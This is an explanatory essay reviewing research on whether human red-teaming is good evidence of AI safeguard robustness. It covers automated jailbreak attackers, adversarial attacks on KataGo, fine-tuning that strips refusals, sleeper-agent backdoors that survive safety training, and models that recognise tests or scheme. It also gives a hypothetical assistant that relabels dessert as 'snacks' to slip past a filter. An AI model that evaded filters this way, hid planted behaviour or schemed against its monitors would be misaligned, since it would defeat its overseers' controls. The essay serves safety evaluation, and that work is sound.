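Attack programs do best when the scenario is fixed, a machine can immediately check whether an attack worked, and the attacker can practise freely. Prompt injection against an AI agent often meets all three conditions. For example, a program can easily check whether the agent sent an email or deleted a file. Trained programs have already outdone people on such tasks, so a developer whose agent has survived only human attackers should not assume that it would survive a program like GPT-Red.

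Public evidence suggests that people are still at least as good as programs at finding universal jailbreaks for a well-guarded chatbot. People broke Constitutional Classifiers before programs did, and the Institute's automated attack included a jailbreak found by people. People need fewer attempts, which matters a lot when the developer bans suspicious accounts. They can also judge whether a long technical answer is useful. A program depends on how its attempts are scored, and Nasr and colleagues describe an attack program that earned high scores during training by repeating a phrase until the target was likely to echo it. Surviving months of work by the best human experts is therefore fairly strong evidence of robustness to universal jailbreaks, as long as attackers can't make hundreds of thousands of attempts unnoticed.

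People also decide what to attack. The Amazon researchers whose report led the US government to restrict Fable 5 found a kind of request that its safeguards should have blocked but didn't. In the experiments that compared people with programs, the organisers chose the requests, the tools and the definition of success beforehand, so none tested whether a program could think of a new kind of misuse.

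## How attack success changes with the attacker's capability

A safeguard tested today will probably face more capable attackers next year. Greater capability might only save attackers time, so that weaker ones would find the same failures after more attempts. A developer could then make up for weak testers by giving them longer. But greater capability might also expose failures that weaker attackers would never find in any realistic number of attempts, in which case even a very long test by weak attackers is poor evidence about strong ones.

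### The gap between attacker and target

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of more than 500 pairs of attacker and target language models from different families, sizes and levels of capability. The attackers used jailbreak methods that imitate human red-teamers. More capable models were better attackers, and attack success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Good attackers also tended to score well on the social science questions in MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, which would make sense if jailbreaking a model is partly persuasion.

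From these results Panfilov and colleagues derived a scaling law that predicts the attack success rate on a given target from the capability gap, meaning how far the attacker is ahead of the target or behind it. A logistic curve is a common way to describe a rate that depends on a gap like this:

ln(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = c + k × g

Here *g* is the gap, *c* sets the success rate when the two sides are equal, and *k* sets how quickly the rate changes. If we measure capability by the share of exam questions a model answers correctly, *s*, we can define the gap as

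g = ln(s_attacker / (1 − s_attacker)) − ln(s_target / (1 − s_target))

If *c* is 0 and *k* is 2 (values invented for illustration), an attacker succeeds on half of all requests against a target as capable as itself. The table uses these values to show how the success rate of an attacker that scores 80% changes as its targets improve.

| Target's exam score | Gap | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
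| 60% | 0.98 | 88% |
| 90% | −0.81 | 16% |
| 98% | −2.51 | 0.7% |

If a developer used this attacker to try 50 independent requests on the strongest target, it would fail on all of them about 72% of the time. Another attacker that also scored 98% would succeed on about 25 of the 50. The developer could easily mistake the weaker attacker's failure for robustness.

Panfilov and colleagues suggest that attackers whose capability stays fixed, such as people, may become ineffective as models improve. If they are right, systems will survive human red-teaming more easily every year, and their survival will be weaker evidence of robustness to stronger optimizers.

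This prediction extends results about models to people, whose capability isn't really fixed because they work in teams and use AI tools. An exam score may also be a poor measure of jailbreaking skill. The target's capability is hard to separate from the developer's work on safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and its experts reportedly still found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. The finding that better models make better attackers avoids this problem because researchers can test it while holding the target fixed.

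*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides a small, more recent comparison. Its attacking program proposes explanations of why an AI agent might fail, tests them with attacks, and keeps those that repeatedly hold up. To check how much of the program's success came from the attacking model, the researchers ran it with Claude Opus 4.8 and then with Qwen-3.7-Max. Both attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro running in the coding agent Claude Code, with one attempt per test case. On one benchmark, Opus succeeded in 77 of 90 cases and Qwen in 63. On two others, Opus succeeded in 21 of 56 cases and Qwen in 19, and Opus in 58 of 98 and Qwen in 52.

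The direction agrees with the scaling law, but only the first difference is large. Two attackers on one target are also too few to establish the shape of a curve. The method of attack sometimes mattered more than the model. On the benchmark where changing the model made a difference of two cases, five methods that all used Qwen had success rates between 0% and 34%.

### A superhuman Go program with a simple weakness

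An attacker that was much worse at Go overall than its target still won almost every game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, each step of which is called a "visit". With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

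Researchers trained a separate program, called an adversary, by having it play KataGo repeatedly. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could query KataGo's network for its response to any position. Training began with old, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

The first adversary got KataGo to end the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games. They trained a new adversary against the repaired version, and it learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture. The table shows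 the new adversary's results against KataGo without the extra rule.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (days on a single V100 processor), or about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Both adversaries lost to human amateurs, so a law based on general Go ability would have predicted that neither had any chance against KataGo. They beat it because they had trained against it specifically, as GPT-Red trains against its targets. Panfilov and colleagues' curve may describe general models that attack with human-like methods, but this result shows that it doesn't apply to every specially trained attacker.

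Many people, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses. Yet a Go expert on the team learned the ring strategy by studying the adversary's games and then, without help from a program, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other people have since used the strategy to beat several other top programs.

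The weakness was therefore hard for people to discover but not hard for them to use. Similarly, even if a safeguard has long survived attacks by people, a trained attacker might find a jailbreak that no tester had thought of, and people who could never have found it might then copy it.

But KataGo's record isn't the same as a red-teaming record. Most of its users wanted to improve their Go or analyse games, and nobody paid them to look for bizarre ways to win. A large prize might have led someone to the ring strategy earlier. The adversary also had an unchanging opponent, a clear result after every game and no risk of being banned, while attackers on a monitored chatbot service may have none of these advantages.

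### Attempts to repair KataGo

In other ways, Go should be easier to defend than a chatbot. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) points out that KataGo is far better than people at its task, that an opponent has only a limited set of legal moves, and that becoming harder to exploit needn't make it worse at ordinary play. Even a beginner can avoid the ring attack once someone explains it.

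From December 2022, KataGo's official training included a small share of games that started with the ring attack already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and won none of its 50 games against one later version that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games at 100,000.

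Tseng and colleagues tested versions of KataGo that had practised on such positions for much longer. They also trained their own version through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo learned to beat it. The table shows how new adversaries performed against these defences. For three of the attacks, the last column gives the attacker's training computation as a share of the defended program's.

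| Defence | KataGo's search per move | Won by the adversary | Attacker's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 512 visits | 91% | 6% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 visits | 65% | – |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 visits | 56% | – |
| Nine rounds, against the final adversary | 65,536 visits | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 visits | 81% | Under 5% |

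KataGo plays above human level from about 64 visits, so it was superhuman in all of these tests. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer. The resulting program reached professional strength but still lost to ring attacks.

The version of KataGo trained over nine rounds could beat all nine adversaries it had practised against. A developer who tested it only against them would have thought it nearly secure. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that changed its size or the arrangement of stones inside it. People handled all the variations easily, but KataGo had to learn each one almost separately.

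The defences made some attacks harder. Adversaries won less often against versions that searched more than they had against the original KataGo. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. Tseng and colleagues' results don't refute this. But by the end of 2023, KataGo had had more than twice as much practice on ring positions, and attackers could still beat it reliably at modest search budgets.

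### Old flaws in well-tested software

The best-known recent example of machines finding flaws people had missed comes from ordinary software. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes as strikingly good at computer security. Anthropic reported that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance.

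SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* lists a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for exceptional security. It also lists a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, and one that could let a program inside a virtual machine corrupt the host computer's memory.

Anthropic published technical details only for some flaws that developers had already patched. A patch is good confirmation that a flaw is real, because the developers had to agree that something needed fixing. When Anthropic announced the findings, thousands of others were still in coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developers privately and gives them time to produce a fix. Outsiders couldn't check those, so the published examples were much better supported than the total number of findings.

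The ages of the flaws show that previous testing missed them, but not how hard anyone had looked. A mistake can survive for 27 years because nobody able to notice it ever read that part of the code closely, so years of use can be as misleading a measure of scrutiny as hours of red-teaming spread over a crowd. The ages also don't show that only Mythos Preview could have found the flaws. Establishing that would require running weaker models on the same code with similar or larger budgets. Several less capable models did find the vulnerabilities that the Amazon researchers had found with Fable 5, though those were different flaws.

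Comparing models on the same target is more informative about capability. SecureWorld reports that Anthropic tested Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on part of the Firefox browser and described a large gap between them. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks, though Firefox didn't necessarily have 181 separate flaws. This is evidence that the model was good at exploiting flaws, which is a different skill from finding them.

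Software suits this kind of search better than language safeguards do. If a malformed video file crashes a program, the attacker knows at once that something went wrong and can run the file again to confirm it. An attacker with a copy of the software can also test it privately as often as they like and, if it is open source, read the code to look for mistakes.

A jailbreak attempt produces text that a person or an automatic grader has to judge. Automatic graders miss some successful jailbreaks, as FAR.AI's did, so an attacker that learns from their grades would abandon some methods that work. Most attackers also have to test a commercial chatbot through its public service, where the developer can ban them. We therefore can't assume that machines will find universal jailbreaks as quickly as they find software flaws. Prompt injections are closer to software flaws, because their success is easier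 to check.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use more capable models too. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it gave access to about 50 organisations that make or protect important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. A correct fix removes a software flaw from every updated copy. Repairs to neural networks are less reliable, as KataGo's developers found when attacks using slightly different rings still worked after their repairs.

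Mao and colleagues turned their program's explanations of why attacks worked into repairs. One repair made an agent check that a person was authorised before it took a sensitive action. On the 90-case benchmark, a set of these repairs lowered the average attack success rate from about 76% to 35%, which was about 14 percentage points better than a general safety filter. But the test used attacks written before the repairs, and the program didn't search for new ones. KataGo's first repairs also worked well until someone retrained the adversary.

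A defender can also let the model spend longer on each answer. Zaremba and colleagues (2025) found that more reasoning time can improve a language model's resistance to attack. KataGo's search works similarly. The adversary won fewer games as KataGo searched more, but increasing the search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million visits, lowered the adversary's win rate only from 97% to 72%. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

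One of the adversaries built by Tseng and colleagues needed about 500 GPU-days of training to win more than 60% of games against KataGo at 256 visits. Raising KataGo's search to 1,024 visits meant the attack needed slightly more than four times as much compute. Compute therefore rose by about the same factor on both sides, but the defender has to run the extra search on every move of every game, while the attacker trains only once. A company with millions of users might not be able to afford extra computation on every request. It could save money by reserving it for suspicious requests, as Anthropic does with its two-stage classifiers.

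Some safeguards may also have few flaws left. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found only one high-risk vulnerability in its newest classifier system. If that system has only a few serious weaknesses, a stronger attacker may find them sooner without finding many others. But if it has hundreds that people are bad at noticing, a developer relying on the bounty results would badly overestimate its robustness to stronger attackers.

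### Telling a steady rise from a plateau

To find out whether capability only saves time, testers could run attackers of different capability on one frozen system and plot each one's success against the resources it uses. If the weaker attackers eventually catch up, capability has mostly made the search more efficient. If they stop improving well below the stronger attackers' success rates, even with a hundred times the resources, the stronger attackers are probably finding failures that the weaker ones can't.

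A curve can also level off because the attacker got stuck. Tseng and colleagues trained nine adversaries in turn, and three did poorly against the versions of KataGo they were meant to beat. Those versions looked unusually robust, but the final adversary later beat all of them. Testers should therefore restart a search from different points and use attackers trained in different ways before concluding that a system has few weaknesses left.

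The overlap between attackers' findings also helps estimate how many failures remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. Suppose one attacker finds 30 failures and another, working independently, finds 40, of which 24 are the same. The second attacker found 80% of the first one's failures. If it found 80% of all failures, there are about 50 in total, and the two attackers together missed about four. If they had four in common instead, the estimate would be 300, and they would have missed 234. The estimate will be too low if some failures are easy for both attackers to find and others are hard for both, which is likely when the attackers are related models.

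Developers also need measurements they can compare across models. They could test every new system with the same old attacker, the best current attacker, and a team of human experts. If the old attacker and the people do worse each year while the best current attacker does as well as ever, Panfilov and colleagues' prediction is coming true, and surviving human attack is losing its value as evidence. If all three do worse at the same budgets, the safeguards are probably improving faster than the attackers. Giving AI tools to a random half of the human experts would show how far such tools can make up for a growing gap.

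## Whether the evidence carries over to training and to the model itself

Bounty hunters and GPT-Red both attacked language models from outside, through their inputs. Further training may also put pressure on a safeguard, as may the defended model itself while it works on a task. Alignment researchers sometimes use human attackers as a stand-in for these pressures. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, had contractors fool an injury filter to learn how to make future AI systems reliable where a single failure could be catastrophic. If people are a good stand-in, failed jailbreaks are also evidence about what training or the model itself could do to a safeguard.

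### Outsiders, training runs and models

The table compares the three on what they can change, what they learn from each attempt, and whether they aim to defeat the safeguard.

| | Outside attacker | Training run | Defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can change | What the model reads | The model's weights | Its own answers and actions |
| Feedback | Usually whether an attempt worked, sometimes a score | A score for each answer, which shows how to adjust every weight | The results of its actions, such as an error when a filter blocks one |
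| Aims to defeat the safeguard | Yes | No, but weakens it if that raises the score | Usually not, unless the safeguard blocks something it is trying to do |

Suppose the kitchen assistant must not discuss desserts, but its developer trains it on ratings from users, who rate it higher when it gives them a brownie recipe. Each high rating adjusts the weights slightly towards answering. After enough training, the assistant may give the recipe to anyone who asks, even though nobody has written a jailbreak.

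The assistant could also get past a safeguard without any change to its weights. Suppose it is planning a birthday menu, and a filter rejects any plan that contains the word "dessert". After one rejection, the assistant lists the cake under "snacks" and the plan is accepted. The filter has failed even though the assistant was only trying to finish the menu.

Training and attacking a model can both use gradient descent, as Nicholas Carlini explains in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Gradient descent repeatedly makes whatever small change most improves a score. A developer uses it to change the model's weights, and an attacker who has the weights can use it to change the input.

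### The argument that people are too weak a stand-in

A person attacking a chatbot chooses a few hundred words and often learns only that the model refused. A training run can adjust billions of weights and gets a score for every answer. If the scoring has a weakness, training may find it even if no person would.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, applies this to plans for aligning AI. Most of these plans use helper systems to train or check the main one. A common helper is a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score the main system's answers. Training then favours answers that the reward model scores highly, including any it overrates. The essay rates the main system's ability to exploit a reward model as medium and its incentive as high. For imitation learning, where a model copies examples, it also rates the ability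 as medium, but the incentive as low. A record of failed jailbreaks is poor evidence about the reward model, because the testers attacked the finished system and never searched for answers the reward model would overrate.

Developers can reduce the problem by collecting new human judgements during training, so that the main system never trains for long against the same reward model. This takes people's time, and it doesn't help with answers that also mislead the people judging them. Developers also can't count on the problem going away as systems improve. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, even programs that play games at a superhuman level have stayed vulnerable, although safety researchers often assumed that more capable systems would naturally become robust.

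Testers are also limited to situations they can create. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that a model might behave unacceptably only in future situations that nobody can yet describe in full. The model will face those situations when they arise, probably without the testers present. It may also know things about itself that testers don't, such as which kinds of task it handles badly or which of its answers a filter from the same family of models tends to pass. How much models know about their own weaknesses is an open question, so this part of the argument is weaker than the part about training.

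### The argument that people are too hostile a stand-in

Other alignment researchers think the comparison with jailbreakers makes alignment look harder than it is. Jailbreakers search for strange inputs because they want the model to fail. In ordinary use, the model isn't searching for ways to fail and may never receive an input like theirs.

They also argue that perfect robustness is the wrong standard. Extreme pain or exhaustion could probably make almost any person act badly, but we still trust people who avoid such situations. A model that knows it is vulnerable to certain inputs could similarly learn to avoid them or ask for help.

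Training also differs from a human opponent in that gradient descent won't adapt to defeat a training method that gives a model good values 99% of the time. By contrast, if a security measure stops 99% of new attacks, attackers will concentrate on the remaining 1%, and the measure may soon stop almost nothing.

The birthday menu example shows where this argument is weakest. A system can find a gap in a safeguard without being hostile if it searches hard for a way to finish its task. People who worry about this compare alignment to computer security because both have to withstand an intelligent search for loopholes, whatever the searcher intends. A model also has a reason to get around any rule that blocks an effective way of reaching its goal.

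Supporters of the argument accept that a badly misaligned model would itself be an adversary, but they would rather focus on training models that never become adversaries than on building safeguards to contain one. So the disagreement is mostly about whether training will produce badly misaligned models, and human jailbreakers provide almost no evidence on that question.

How well human red-teaming stands in for pressure from the model itself therefore depends on the model's task. Jailbreakers test the safeguards much harder than the model is likely to on its own when it answers a question about cooking. But if it works for days on a task and is rewarded only for finishing, it may make thousands of attempts to get past an obstacle, and a record of failed jailbreaks could make its safeguards look stronger than they are.

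### Tampering as a harder test than typing

If training can reach weaknesses that people miss, testers can also use it to find them. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared attacks on a model's inputs with attacks on its weights and activations. They borrowed the idea of a safety margin from engineers, who design buildings to carry several times the load they expect. A model that withstands tampering should also withstand the weaker attacks it will meet in use.

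Most of their experiments concerned unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, forget biology that someone could misuse. They saved eight versions from each method, at different stages of training, and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65. Then they ran five input attacks and six tampering attacks on each version and gave it a multiple-choice biology test. The table shows the share of questions that the original model and the best version from each of four methods answered correctly.

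| Model | Before any attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who tried only input attacks on the model with Representation Rerouting would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Fine-tuning (further training) recovered most of it within 16 small updates. For six of the eight methods, a single update raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. One update seems too little to teach a model so much biology, so the knowledge was probably still there. Tamper Attack Resistance held up better, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently.

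Che and colleagues tested whether tampering could give a cautious estimate of how well untried attacks would work. For each model, they compared the more successful of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five input attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, known only to the authors connected with the Institute, on 60 of the 65.

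There is a good theoretical reason to expect this. An input can affect a model's answer only by changing its activations, so an attacker who can set the activations directly can, in principle, produce any effect that an input could, and some that no input could. The search is also easier, because an attacker can adjust activations by tiny amounts, whereas words have to change one at a time. Another thousand hours of human red-teaming would still leave most inputs untried.

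The reason applies less directly to fine-tuning, which changes weights, and it doesn't guarantee that a particular tampering attack will find the best change. On the original model, the best input attack did better than the best tampering attack. The count of 64 out of 65 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Many of the 65 were versions of the same model from different stages of training, so the number of independent results is closer to the number of methods.

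Being cautious also has a drawback. Tampering raised the score of the model with Representation Rerouting to 66%, while the best input attack reached only 28%. Either some undiscovered input would recover much more of the knowledge, or no such input exists and the tampering test greatly overstates the danger from people who can only send the model inputs. Nearly every model in the study failed under tampering, so a company that sold access to a model without releasing its weights would learn little from the test.

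Other tampering attacks may be more useful for comparing models. Disturbing the activations, removing some of the weights or fine-tuning on harmless text recovered less knowledge, but these attacks tended to work better on models where input attacks also worked better. Che and colleagues also used the results of four other attacks to predict how well the most successful input attack would do on each model. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were input attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks.

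Similar patterns appeared in nine versions of the same Llama model, eight of which had extra training to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than input attacks. Nine models were too few to show a clear correlation between the results of tampering and input attacks in general, but tampering results did correlate with those of a private attack that works through conversation.

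All these models came from one small Llama model, and none of the input attacks was a long campaign by skilled people. So no one has yet tested whether tampering gives a better limit than another thousand hours of expert work. Tampering with a model also doesn't test separate classifiers, account bans or monitoring, which may provide most of a product's protection, as the classifiers did in Anthropic's prototype.

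Anyone can tamper with a model whose weights are public, so tampering is part of the threat. Che and colleagues note that Meta doesn't mention tampering attacks in its published accounts of red-teaming Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release.

### How one training prompt removed refusals

In a more extreme example from February 2026, Microsoft researchers trained 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, *GRP-Obliteration*). They used a form of reinforcement learning that developers normally use to make models more helpful. The model writes several answers to a request, another model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Here the highest scores went to answers that did what the harmful request asked. Another term in the training kept the model close to its original behaviour in other respects.

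Training OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on a single request was enough to make it answer more harmful requests. The training request was for a fake news article that could cause panic, and it mentioned no violence or crime. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model answered on five standard tests before and after this training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench | 13% | 93% |
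| AdvBench | 0% | 94% |
| HarmBench | 0% | 96% |
| JailbreakBench | 0% | 91% |
| StrongREJECT | 0% | 46% |

The model became more compliant on many subjects, although it had trained on only one. Its scores for mathematics and general knowledge didn't fall, but its score for following precise instructions dropped from 69% to 59%. Across the 15 models, training on the single request gave a better trade-off between removing refusals and preserving ability than two earlier methods that edit a model's weights.

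Training seems to have changed judgments of harm as well as refusals. Russinovich and colleagues asked another of the models, Gemma3-12B, to rate 100 requests for harmfulness from 0 to 9. Its average rating fell from 7.97 before training to 5.96 afterwards, and it rated 93 of the requests less harmful than before. If a developer uses a model to judge harm as well as to answer questions, the same training could therefore weaken both the harm judgments and the refusals.

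These results show that resistance to inputs and resistance to training are different properties. GPT-OSS-20B refused nearly every request on four of the five tests, yet a small amount of training removed most of its refusals. But the tests used fixed requests that nobody adapted to the model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model which survived months of expert attack would lose its refusals as easily, though a record of failed jailbreaks wouldn't rule that out. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

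The training also deliberately rewarded the model for carrying out harmful requests. An ordinary training run wouldn't do this, so it would probably weaken refusals more slowly, if at all. However, Russinovich and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on data that looked harmless made models less safe. In its post about the work, Microsoft (2026) says it isn't calling today's alignment methods ineffective, since they reduce harmful answers in many real products, but it advises teams that adapt a model to test its safety alongside its abilities. Any red-teaming done before the adaptation tested a model with different weights.

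A training run is also limited by its feedback, as a later defence shows. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a version of the open model Qwen3-14B prepared for this kind of attack. Once someone removes its refusals, it tends to give detailed, confident answers that contain a fatal flaw. The researchers removed the refusals with Microsoft's method, but between 53% and 65% of the resulting answers had a fatal flaw, compared with 7% to 8% for an undefended model. When the model reasoned before answering, a second set of graders found such flaws in 36% to 38% of answers, still well above the undefended model's rate.

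The attack could not correct this because its scoring never checked whether an answer was right. The version with the largest training budget scored excellently, though more than half of its answers were useless. An attacker expert enough to check the answers could include accuracy in the score and might do better. So training can be much better than a person at finding what its score measures and still miss a flaw that an expert would notice at once.

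### Planted behaviour that survived safety training

Developers often train a model on the failures that red-teamers find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested what happens if a model has a harmful behaviour that testers haven't triggered. They trained language models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared in the input, and then to do something harmful. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could survive every standard kind of safety training that Hubinger and colleagues tried, including adversarial training on examples of bad behaviour. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find instead of removing it.

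A developer in that position would have seen failures become rarer with each round of red-teaming and might have concluded that the model was getting safer. This problem is more serious than the overfitting Redwood Research suspected in its injury filter, because some of the sleeper agents had learned to hide the behaviour that the training was meant to remove.

The experiment, now more than two years old, shows that when training on a set of tests stops a model from failing them, it may have changed only the conditions under which the model misbehaves. The researchers planted the misbehaviour themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that models acquire such behaviour in ordinary training.

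### When a model can recognise a test

Even if no one has planted a trigger, a model that can tell it is being tested could behave better than usual, pass every test, and still be unsafe in use. Kaur warns that a model could hide its abilities, and in principle it could also hide its willingness to cause harm. Relying on a human red-teaming record means assuming that the model responds to a tester as it would to a criminal who used the same words. This is reasonable for most jailbreaks, because a separate classifier treats identical text the same way. The assumption is much less secure when predicting what an AI agent would do on its own during real work.

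Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* asks how much a clean record should reassure a developer who fears that a model is scheming, meaning that it intentionally tries to subvert its safety measures. The answer depends on the Bayes factor, which is how many times likelier a clean record is from a harmless model than from a scheming one. If the developer starts with a 20% suspicion, a harmless model is four times as likely as a scheming one. After a clean record with Bayes factor *B*, the chance that the model is scheming is

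1 / (1 + 4B)

Redwood Research thinks that behavioural red-teaming might achieve a factor of 2, which would lower the chance that a model is scheming from 20% to about 11%. In its example, a developer who wants to stop 95% of scheming models and no more than 10% of harmless ones needs a factor of about 20, which would lower the chance to 1.2%. A test that is right 90% of the time for both scheming and harmless models has a factor of only 9. These figures are one researcher's judgement, not measurements, but they show how accurate a test must be before a clean result is strong evidence.

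Training on similar tests makes a clean record even weaker evidence, because the model may have learned to recognise them. Developers still have good reason to do such training, since it also helps against jailbreaks. The amount of testing also limits the evidence. Redwood Research estimates that a developer could test perhaps a thousandth as many inputs as the model will receive in use. By the rule of three, a test with no failures would then be compatible with 3,000 failures in use. That figure assumes that the model behaves the same in testing and in use, so it is too optimistic if the model doesn't.

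A stronger automated search wouldn't necessarily help, because a strong enough search will probably find inputs that make even a harmless model behave badly. Current models are not robust to such attacks, so the developer has to decide whether a failure comes from a hidden aim or only from confusion. Tampering with a model's activations has the same problem. It might bring out a hidden behaviour without the situation that normally triggers it, but it might also create behaviour the model would never have shown. Redwood Research doubts that such methods can give the strong evidence a developer needs.

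Red-teaming can be more informative when it finds something. If a model took a series of deliberate steps to escape and lied about them, that would be strong evidence of scheming. Redwood Research therefore still recommends some behavioural red-teaming, but advises a responsible developer in a hurry to put three times as much effort into other forms of AI control. These limit the harm a model could do even if it were scheming. Where one model monitors another, Redwood proposes continuing to red-team the monitor throughout deployment, when testers can base their tests on real work.
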